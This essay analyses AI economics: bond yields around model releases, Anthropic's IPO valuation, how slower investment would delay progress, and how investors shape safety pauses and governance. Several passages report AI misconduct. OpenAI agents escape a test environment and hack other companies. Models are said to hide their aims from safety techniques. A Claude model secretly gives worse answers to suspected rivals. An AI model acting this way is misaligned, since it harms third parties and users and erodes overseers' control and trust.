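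*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of expected growth on saving also depends on what people will be able to buy. If people expect AI to produce a $200,000 treatment that adds ten healthy years to their lives, they have a very good reason to save, however rich they expect to be.

### How bond yields move when companies release models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests whether bond investors take AI into account by checking whether yields move when a better model comes out. The latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It compares how yields moved around these releases with how they moved around thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates.

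Yields on long-term government bonds fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the releases, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the models.

Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the release dates and later around the other 13. Yields fell mostly around the 17 dates with faster-than-expected progress. The changes around the other dates were small enough to be due to chance.

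The statistical evidence is fairly good but not overwhelming. If releases had no connection with yields, a result as strong as the one for all 30 dates would occur about 4% of the time when measured over 15 trading days on either side of each date, and 13% of the time over 30 trading days on either side. Sixteen of the dates were in 2025, so many of these periods overlap. GPT-4 also came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which was a much more obvious reason for yields to move. The result changes little if any single date is left out, but leaving out certain groups of two or three makes it too weak to be sure of.

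Economists disagree about why yields fell:

| Reading | Why good AI news would lower yields |
|---|---|
| Less growth | Investors expect people to be poorer than they previously thought |
| Less danger | Investors think extinction, or a world in which money no longer matters, is less likely |
| Unequal gains | The people who buy bonds expect to lose income to AI |
| More saving | AI makes shareholders richer, and rich people save much of what they gain |
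| Safer government debt | Faster growth brings in more tax, so the government can repay its debts more easily |

The interpretations based on growth and danger follow from the same kind of model that Chow and colleagues used, but the numbers they require are hard to believe. For growth alone to explain the results, each release would have to lower expected yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points. Over 30 releases that adds up to 1.5 points, which would take an investor's forecast from 2% growth to 0.5%. It would be strange for faster-than-expected AI progress to make investors that pessimistic.

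*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) argues for the reading about government debt. American tax revenue rises faster than spending when the economy grows, and the paper estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would make existing US debt worth $1.3 trillion more. But Congress might give the extra revenue away in tax cuts. Andrews and Farboodi also found that the cost of insuring US debt against default mostly did not change around the releases, which counts against this reading.

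Björkegren (2025) found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones. This may be because investors think closed models mainly benefit their owners while open ones spread the gains, though other explanations are possible.

PIMCO, a large bond investor, takes the study seriously and suggests that AI might lower real rates in the medium term even if it eventually raises growth. If so, investors could expect a great deal from AI even with rates at about 3%. The study weakens the objection that bond investors have never thought about AI, but it also weakens the argument that low rates show they don't expect AGI.

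### What Anthropic's share price requires

Anthropic sold 980 million shares on 18 November 2026 for $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78 (Krudy, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including shares that employees and others have a right to but don't yet own (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). The next day the shares closed at just over $97, up 17%, while US indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

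In June, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, the data company PitchBook published an estimate of the revenue it would need to be worth that much. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, calculated it in three steps:

1. Assume that shareholders require a return of 12% a year and that the company's cash flow eventually grows by 3% a year.
2. On those terms, a value of $965 billion requires $120–135 billion of free cash flow in 2030.
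3. If 30% to 35% of revenue ends up as free cash flow, that requires $345–450 billion of revenue.

The table scales this up to the November prices. The last column uses the 40% to 45% of revenue that Rolfes assumes in the most optimistic case.

| Value of Anthropic | Free cash flow needed in 2030 | Revenue needed if 30–35% becomes free cash flow | Revenue needed if 40–45% does |
|---|---|---|---|
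| $965 billion (June) | $120–135 billion | $345–450 billion | $270–340 billion |
| $1.5 trillion ($83 a share) | $190–210 billion | $540–700 billion | $410–520 billion |
| $1.75 trillion ($97 a share) | $220–245 billion | $630–820 billion | $480–610 billion |

The November figures are about 5% too high, because investors had five fewer months to wait until 2030. Even so, to justify the listing price at the lower margin, Anthropic's revenue has to grow to eight to ten times its third-quarter rate. Rolfes thought even the growth needed to justify the June valuation had no precedent for a company of this size.

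But Anthropic could reach that revenue without AGI. If it charged half of what the same work costs now, it would need to do only about 2% of the world's paid work. So the buyers may simply be betting on an extremely successful software company.

They may also be betting on AGI at long odds. Suppose Anthropic would be worth $6.5 trillion if AGI arrived by 2030 and $250 billion if it didn't, which is within the range of Rolfes's worst case. Investors who gave AGI a one-in-five chance would then value the company at

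0.2 × $6.5 trillion + 0.8 × $0.25 trillion = $1.5 trillion

Nobody can tell from the share price alone which of these bets investors are making or when they expect the profits. To an investor who requires a 12% annual return, a $100 profit in 2030 is worth the same as a $176 profit in 2035.

Share prices might even fall if investors became convinced that AGI was close. If real interest rates rose as Chow and colleagues expect, future profits would be worth much less today. A profit of $100 due in ten years is worth $74 at a rate of 3% but only $35 at 11%, so profits would have to more than double to keep the share price unchanged. Andrews and Farboodi found that Nvidia's shares and the wider stock market mostly behaved as usual around model releases.

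### Why Anthropic can succeed while investors doubt the industry

In the week before the listing, Bank of America surveyed fund managers around the world, and a record net 38% said companies were overinvesting, according to *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026). The net figure is the share who said companies were investing too much minus the share who said too little. For example, it would be 38% if 50% said too much and 12% said too little.

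*Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) also reports that only 16% of managers in the survey wanted companies to spend more, and that 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut within six months. Managers most often named hyperscalers' bonds as the most likely place for a debt-market crisis to start. About a third chose an AI bubble as the biggest unlikely-but-serious risk to markets, according to EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026).

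The fund managers' holdings suggested less gloom than their answers did. They held only 3.6% of their funds in cash, and more of them still held unusually large shares of technology stocks than unusually small ones, though that lead had shrunk from 37 percentage points to 12 in a month. Eastmoney's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026) reports that the survey covered only 169 people, who together manage $461 billion. That sum is less than a third of Anthropic's value.

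The survey asked about spending, so it is poor evidence about when investors expect AGI. A manager who expects AGI in 2029 could still believe that the hyperscalers are paying too much for data centres and that the gains will go to customers because of competition.

The same manager could sensibly buy Anthropic's shares. Anthropic rents most of its compute, so if the hyperscalers have built too much, it should be able to rent more cheaply. It spent about half of its second-quarter revenue on compute. If rents fell by a fifth, it would keep roughly another 10% of its revenue, at the expense of the data centres' owners.

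Anthropic could also do well by taking most of a disappointing market. If customers worldwide paid $1 trillion for AI in 2030 and Anthropic got $600 billion of it, its shareholders would have about what the listing price required. But by Cahn's method, the industry would need well over $1 trillion that year if the hyperscalers spent $1 trillion a year from 2027. It would fall short overall, and Anthropic's rivals would have only $400 billion to share.

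The listing price is also a poor measure of average opinion. Anthropic sold only about 5% of its shares, so it needed far fewer buyers than a sale of the whole company would have. Investors who thought $83 was too much, such as Will Hobbs of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, did not have to buy. And because Anthropic was the first company devoted entirely to AI to sell shares to the public, people who wanted shares in such a company had no alternative. Sam Altman, whose company plans to list in 2027, said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded the supply.

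A collapse in the industry would still hurt Anthropic. Cheaper rents would help it only with capacity that it has yet to order or can renegotiate, and it would have to pay the agreed price for the rest.

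## What happens to AI progress if investment slows

A collapse in AI investment would leave companies with less compute for their next models. Progress would slow, though probably less sharply than spending, because the quality of next year's models depends on much more than this year's budget.

### From money to better models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimates that the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Such a run costs about $500 million, and the next generation may cost $1–10 billion. If this spending doesn't bring in revenue, companies may cut it sharply. Progress would then depend more on better algorithms, which here means any way of getting a better model from the same compute.

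A cut in spending reduces planned compute by a smaller percentage, because companies keep the chips they already own. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and planned to buy another 100,000 next year. If it halves the order, it will have 150,000 chips, which is 25% fewer than planned but 50% more than it has now.

Research could still lose more than its share of compute. Bengio and colleagues say that research and development has taken up most of AI companies' spending on compute. A company short of money will probably keep the chips that serve paying customers. If research uses 60 of every 100 chips and the company gives up 20, all from research, then research loses a third of its chips while the company's total falls by a fifth.

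Ability also depends only loosely on compute. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text, yet scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. That stage needs compute too, but at first it needed very little. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, it offered gains comparable to those from larger pretraining runs for a tiny fraction of the cost.

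### How long a thousandfold gain would take

If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute (the two multiplied together) grows 15-fold a year. A thousandfold gain then takes

log 1,000 / log 15 ≈ 2.6 years

If compute growth slows to a doubling each year, effective compute grows sixfold a year and the same gain takes 3.9 years. The delay is only 1.3 years because algorithms keep improving as fast as before.

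They probably wouldn't. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, so they need a lot of compute to test them. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, the algorithms improve only 1.6-fold a year:

| Case | Compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
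| No slowdown | 5× | 3× | 2.6 |
| Only compute slows | 2× | 3× | 3.9 |
| Half of algorithmic progress depends on compute | 2× | 2.2× | 4.7 |
| All of it does | 2× | 1.6× | 5.9 |

The delay in the last row is 3.4 years, more than twice as long as when only compute slows.

Some algorithms also help more in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. So part of the apparent progress in algorithms would disappear if training runs stopped growing. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time.

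Better data also counts as algorithmic progress here, and it may depend less on compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. A company with less money for chips could still filter its data better. But the largest run in the study was about ten million times smaller than today's largest, so the relative gains from data and models may be very different at the frontier.

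### A forecast of the delay

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. It assumes that task length depends on effective compute and that algorithms improve when companies use more compute for experiments, though each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

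From 2019 to 2025, task length doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's research compute also grew at a steady rate. Given the assumptions, this implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute takes twice as long to double, task length does too.

To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Task length rose with training compute in roughly straight lines of similar slope on logarithmic scales. The lines flattened a little for the largest models, which suggests returns to compute may shrink.

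They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own 2025 forecast of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models would complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would come seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If returns to compute do shrink, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability would be seven years instead of two.

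OpenAI's forecast was not a forecast of a crash. By the same rule, an actual fall in spending would cause longer delays.

These dates are already outdated, though, because Claude Opus 4.6 reached 719 minutes in February 2026, less than four doublings short of a month's work (about 167 hours). The next table starts from that result, keeps the seven-month doubling time, and halves the growth rate from January 2028, roughly when a cut in investment made now would start to reduce the supply of new compute.

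| Task that a model completes half the time | No slowdown | Slowdown from 2028 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | Spring 2028 | Summer 2028 | 4 months |
| One year of work | Mid-2030 | Autumn 2032 | 2.4 years |

Task length grew about twice as fast as this in the year to February 2026. At that pace, models would reach one-month tasks in early 2027, before a funding cut could cause much delay.

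METR's original paper on task length, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), also predicted that limits on compute would slow the trend only somewhat, because companies would invest more in algorithms. That may happen when chips or electricity are scarce but money is plentiful. After a crash, companies would also have less to spend on researchers. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that if research staff kept growing as before, halving compute growth would cut the growth of task length by about 45% instead of 50%, so even protecting every research job would help very little.

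### Why the chance of AGI may be highest before spending slows

AI spending can't keep growing at its current rate for long unless AI soon makes the economy much bigger. If spending grew by 84% a year, as the four largest hyperscalers' capital spending did in the third quarter, it would rise from about $550 billion in 2026 to more than $11 trillion in 2031, or a tenth of today's world output.

This suggests that AGI is most likely to arrive in the years before the slowdown, when effective compute grows fastest. Suppose AGI needs up to ten billion times today's effective compute, and each of the ten tenfold steps up to that level has a 10% chance of being the one that produces it. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, companies take almost 1.2 steps a year, so the chance of AGI is about 12% a year, or 47% over four years. If growth then slows to 3.2-fold a year, as in the last row of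 the first table, the chance falls to about 5% a year, or 20% over the next four years.

If so, investors who reach 2030 without AGI should expect a much longer wait than they expected in 2026. An early funding cut would also cause the longest delay, because it would slow progress in the years when companies would otherwise have made the most.

The result depends on assuming that AGI is equally likely to arrive during each tenfold increase in effective compute. If AGI needs at least 100,000 times today's effective compute, four years of growth at 15-fold a year would not be enough, and AGI could arrive only in the slower years that follow. The argument also fails if AI speeds up research enough to make up for slower growth in compute.

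### What could soften the blow

Much of the next few years' compute already has funding. Leicht argues in *Bubble Politics* that a crash would reduce developers' access to compute and make it harder to keep staff, but would not stop progress, because all the compute needed to build AGI is arguably on its way. A large buildout also takes years. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* predicts that companies will not finish installing most units of an Nvidia system announced for 2027 until 2029. But Leicht's claim about AGI is a guess, since nobody knows how much compute AGI needs. Buyers can also get out of some of their commitments, and a finished data centre contributes nothing to research unless someone can pay to use it.

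Cheaper chips would help as well. Nvidia's margins are so high that it could halve its prices and still cover the direct cost of its products. If chips are half the cost of a data centre, halving their price cuts the total cost by a quarter. A company with half its old budget could then build two thirds as much as before. Chips from bankrupt companies would be cheaper still, but reselling them does not increase the world's supply.

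Governments might replace some of the lost money, but few could replace much of it, since Meta's planned spending alone exceeds almost every country's military budget. Leicht also points out that AI investment relies on political support, which a crash would weaken. If private investors had just lost hundreds of billions of dollars, officials might find it hard to justify spending public money on the same data centres.

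### The acceleration in pretraining

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published by OpenAI's chief scientist on 22 November 2026, reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. The measure is log-perplexity, or loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the words or word fragments that come next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next fragment a probability of about 40%, and the later model about 47%.

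METR analysts Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the old rate, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

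This is some evidence against a long delay, because a company that is quickly finding better methods needs less new compute for each improvement. But loss also falls when a company uses more compute, so a chart of loss over time can't show how much of the fall came from better methods.

The LessWrong forum user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, using compute it already had. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model released around the time of the break in much the same way. If gw is right, OpenAI can't repeat most of this jump without buying more compute.

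The break may also be weaker evidence about ability than it seems. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures of capability stayed on trend. METR's researchers suggest this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output. Toby Ord suspects that OpenAI's measurement method explains the shape of its curve. Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

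The earlier part of OpenAI's record is better evidence that progress can continue without better pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet OpenAI's models became far more capable in that time, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that from April 2024 the best score on its index of AI capability rose almost twice as fast as before. Companies spent heavily throughout this period, though, so this record does not show what they could do with less money.

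### If AI does more of the research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not labour, limits research, which rules out AI researchers greatly speeding up progress by themselves. That assumption looks weaker than it did in 2025. In November 2026, METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it shows that AI has probably already doubled the pace of progress there from what it was before AI contributed much. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that additional AI labour has roughly doubled the speed of research without running into a compute shortage, though he thinks one could still become a problem later.

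Such a gain could offset a large cut in funding. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress in the first example, algorithms would improve ninefold a year instead of threefold. A thousandfold gain would take 2.4 years even if compute only doubled each year, slightly less than with no slowdown and no help from AI. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute growth, the same thousandfold gain would take 4.2 years. The longer figure is probably closer to what would happen after a crash, because AI systems that do research need compute too, and a company that loses its funding can afford to run fewer of them.

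### A delay and a halt

If investors cut funding at the end of 2026, milestones due before 2029 would probably be only a few months late. A milestone that needs a thousand times as much effective compute might be one to three and a half years late, if slow growth lasted that long. The seven-year delays in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast are possible for long tasks that need high reliability, but they become less likely the more AI speeds up its own development.

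Stopping progress would take much more than a fall in investment. Even if research compute never grew again, researchers could use the same chips for new experiments every year. In one version of the equation that Whitfill and colleagues use for algorithmic progress, a constant amount of compute produces the same absolute improvement each year. Algorithms that had been improving threefold a year would then be about twice as efficient after one year and 12 times as efficient after ten. If threefold growth continued instead, they would be 59,000 times as efficient after ten years.

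Open-weight models offer a rough real-world comparison. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, with pretraining quality held constant, open-weight models still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall (confidence interval 35% to 75%). He is unsure whether this holds for closed models. Open-weight developers could also spend more on later stages of training, which might be impossible after a crash.

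Companies might also recover some of the lost time. If their compute doubled each year for two years, they would have four times today's compute instead of 25 times. If funding then returned, they could buy the missing chips, perhaps at lower prices, and use them to apply what researchers had learned in the meantime. According to gw, OpenAI made up for two slow years of pretraining in about six months.

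## How investors' expectations affect companies' safety commitments

A company that pauses a model for safety loses time while its rivals keep going. If its share price depends on fast growth, the pause can also cost its shareholders a lot of money. Managers therefore have a reason not to promise pauses and to withdraw any such promises they have already made.

### What a pause would cost shareholders

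A company that stops training its next model can keep selling its current ones, but it starts to lose customers some months later, when rivals release something better. If the pause lasts longer than about three months, even a free open-weight model might catch up.

Costs keep rising during a pause. Suppose a company takes in $5 billion a month, expects sales to grow by 5% a month, and has signed contracts that will raise its costs to $6 billion a month in six months. If sales grow as planned, they will reach $6.7 billion a month by then and the company will make a monthly profit of $700 million, but if a pause keeps sales at $5 billion, it will lose $1 billion a month.

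The loss to shareholders can be much larger, because a share price reflects many years of expected profit. The table uses Anthropic's value at its listing price and the 12% yearly return that Rolfes assumed. In this scenario, a company that pauses alone permanently loses a fifth of its future profits to rivals.

| Six-month pause | Value of the company | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,500 billion | $0 |
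| All companies pause, and profits come six months late | $1,417 billion | $83 billion |
| One company pauses alone | $1,134 billion | $366 billion |

More than three quarters of the loss in the last row comes from rivals taking business, so even a company that cared only about its share price would much prefer a pause that everyone observed to pausing alone.

A pause might also prevent an accident that would make the shares worthless. If so, shareholders who cared only about their own money should accept a joint pause when the chance of such an accident is above 5.5%, and a pause by their company alone when it is above 24%. But the accident could also hurt people who own no shares, and they would want the company to pause at a much lower risk.

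### How Anthropic's scaling policy changed

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and describes it as the first of its kind. More than 16 companies later agreed to follow safety plans of their own. The policy sorted models into safety levels, an idea borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic would test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and more dangerous models would need stronger safeguards.

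Anthropic wrote that its safety system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards were not ready in time. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay from June 2026, points out that the company also reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them. Many people understood the commitment to be firmer. One critic recalls employees saying, on more than a dozen occasions, that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast to resist the sirens.

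| Date | Change | Anthropic's most recent valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | First policy implies a pause if safeguards fall behind | About $4 billion |
| October 2024 | Version 2.0 replaces some numerical limits with descriptions | About $18 billion |
| February 2026 | Version 3.0 removes the pause commitment | $380 billion |
| By June 2026 | Version 3.2 gives Anthropic's trustees more say over outside reviews | $965 billion |

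The 2024 change made the policy harder for outsiders to check. Anyone with the results can tell whether a model completed half of a set of tasks, but people can disagree about whether it would give "significant" help to a terrorist. Within a week, SaferAI, an independent group that grades AI companies' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, which moved it from "moderate" to "weak". A year later SaferAI cut the score again, to 1.7.

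Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy went much further, replacing the pause commitment with a roadmap of nonbinding goals, regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside reviews. It also turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Traders on a prediction market had once put the chance that the policy would ever lead to a pause at about one in three, but by June they put it at 2%.

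Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argued that if it alone stopped development, the developers with the weakest protections would take the lead. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, largely agreed, according to the essay. It noted that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in use, and it preferred a weaker but honest promise to one the company would not keep. But it warned that companies that had copied Anthropic's policy might now weaken their own commitments too.

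Critics think Anthropic dropped the commitment for financial reasons. It did so the same month it raised $30 billion, and *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that investors who had just paid for rapid growth would not have let the company stop.

The matching dates are very weak evidence that investors influenced Anthropic's policy. The company's value rose so steadily that almost any change to the policy would have come at a higher valuation than the previous change did. That includes the changes in version 3.2, which strengthened outside oversight.

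Other companies' policies are somewhat better evidence, and they point to competition more than to fundraising. In 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind, which can draw on Alphabet's profits instead of raising money from outside investors, also said its adoption of some safeguards might depend on what the rest of the industry did.

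But the two explanations are hard to separate. Falling behind a rival is more dangerous for a company whose investors expect it to win, and Anthropic could believe its argument and also find it convenient. A better test is whether the company would slow down if its rivals agreed to do the same.

### The conditions in "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI research done by AI might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing progress across the whole frontier. They didn't promise that their own companies would slow down, and they wrote that every company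 and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps in September:

| Step | Who must act | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's | Each company | Committed to doing this alone |
| Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Companies in democratic countries, with government support | Needs the others |
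| An agreement that includes authoritarian countries | Governments | Needs the others |

Anthropic accepted scrutiny unilaterally but made slowing down depend on others, as the figures for a lone and a joint pause would lead you to expect. Amodei wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage.

In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, whereas the 2023 policy tied a pause to test results.

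In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but thought it didn't go nearly far enough. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States negotiates a longer slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead would allow without such a deal.

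Even willing companies would struggle to agree on a limit. Pachocki proposed one based on pretraining loss. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) responds to the proposal with Anthropic's own loss curve and several objections, two of which appear in the Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The first is that each company measures loss on its own private code, so nobody can compare the numbers. The second is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

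OpenAI has nevertheless paused training alone. In July it disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, and Altman said the breach had forced it to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman and Greg Brockman later wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost".

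So a company with heavy losses and impatient investors can stop training, at least briefly and after a serious accident. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra that September and a successor by November. Its revenue then stalled, but the pause probably wasn't the cause, since OpenAI had also been cutting prices and customers would hardly have noticed a gap in training so soon.

### What Anthropic tells investors about catastrophe

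About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's October prospectus deal with threats to its business. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warns advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It says its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, so it may become less able to measure whether they are safe. It also warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophe.

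The warning about insurance matters for the decision to pause because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. If an accident did $5 trillion of damage and ruined a company worth $1.5 trillion, other people would bear most of the loss, so the company's share price would give it too little reason to be careful.

Listed companies have to describe their risks, and investors can sue them for misleading statements. But a warning also protects a company from such lawsuits, so it is only weak evidence that managers will act on the risk. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger and how much the company is willing to give up for safety, because Anthropic wants to sound as normal as possible.

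Disclosure works best when outsiders can object to something specific. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page safety document. Researchers found a passage in it describing a hidden restriction. If a user appeared to be developing a rival frontier system with the model, it would give worse answers without telling them. About a day after the complaints began, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible but did not remove it. Companies do not have to announce a decision to start a training run, so outsiders could not have objected to one as quickly.

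Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors can therefore accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but they aren't obliged to pause. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them for getting the balance wrong.

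### Who could order a delay, and who could overrule it

Anthropic has an unusual set of owners. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board. Its seven founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, gives the division of the seven board seats after the listing:

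| Who | What they can do about a delay | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Stop or restart training and releases | The board supervises them |
| The board | Tell managers to wait or to go ahead | The trust and the founders choose its members |
| The trust | Elect and remove four directors | It has no authority over strategy or daily management |
| The founders | Elect the other three directors and win general votes | They cannot elect a majority of the board alone |
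| Public shareholders | Sell their shares | They can be outvoted by the founders |
| Suppliers such as Amazon and Google | Use their rights under contracts | Their shares carry no general vote |

If Anthropic's trustees wanted to delay a model that Amodei wanted to release, they couldn't order the delay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies them any say over daily management or strategy. They would have to persuade the four directors they elected, who could outvote the other three, or replace those directors with people who agreed with them. That could take weeks, and the model might already be on sale by then.

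The trustees might not have the final say either, since, according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. He also sees the trust as a body more for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Its four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist who advises the government on security, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Version 3.2 of the scaling policy gives them some help with technical questions by letting the trust demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers, but those reviews cover models that Anthropic has already built.

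Public shareholders could not force Anthropic to resume training as long as the founders agreed with one another. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares. Other shareholders would then decide any question put to a general vote. The special share also lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days.

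Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth $20 billion at the listing price. In the earlier example, each would lose about $4.9 billion if the company paused alone. However, all the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, so each would personally lose closer to $1 billion.

Investors can still put pressure on Anthropic through its share price, because it pays employees partly in shares and may need to sell more shares. The listing has weakened that pressure for now, because Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and a private sale to suppliers, well above the compute bills due in the following year. Suppliers could use their contractual rights to put pressure on the company, though Zinner stresses that having these rights doesn't show that anyone has used them this way.

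### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI offers clearer evidence that investors can change how an AI company is run. Until 2025 a nonprofit controlled its business and capped what investors could earn. Investors wanted that changed and wrote the demand into their deals. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

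OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation and removed its cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

The plan needed the consent of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who obtained safety conditions in return. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. A Foundation committee can halt a model's release.

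On paper, that committee can delay a release more directly than Anthropic's trust can. But it was less independent than it sounds, because most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

The conditions OpenAI's investors set show how investors can get what they want without a vote, by attaching terms to money a company badly needs. Those conditions concerned profits and control, so they are not evidence that investors asked OpenAI to weaken a safety rule. Anthropic's critics have no comparable document linking investors to the change in its scaling policy.

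### Whether anyone pays for safety

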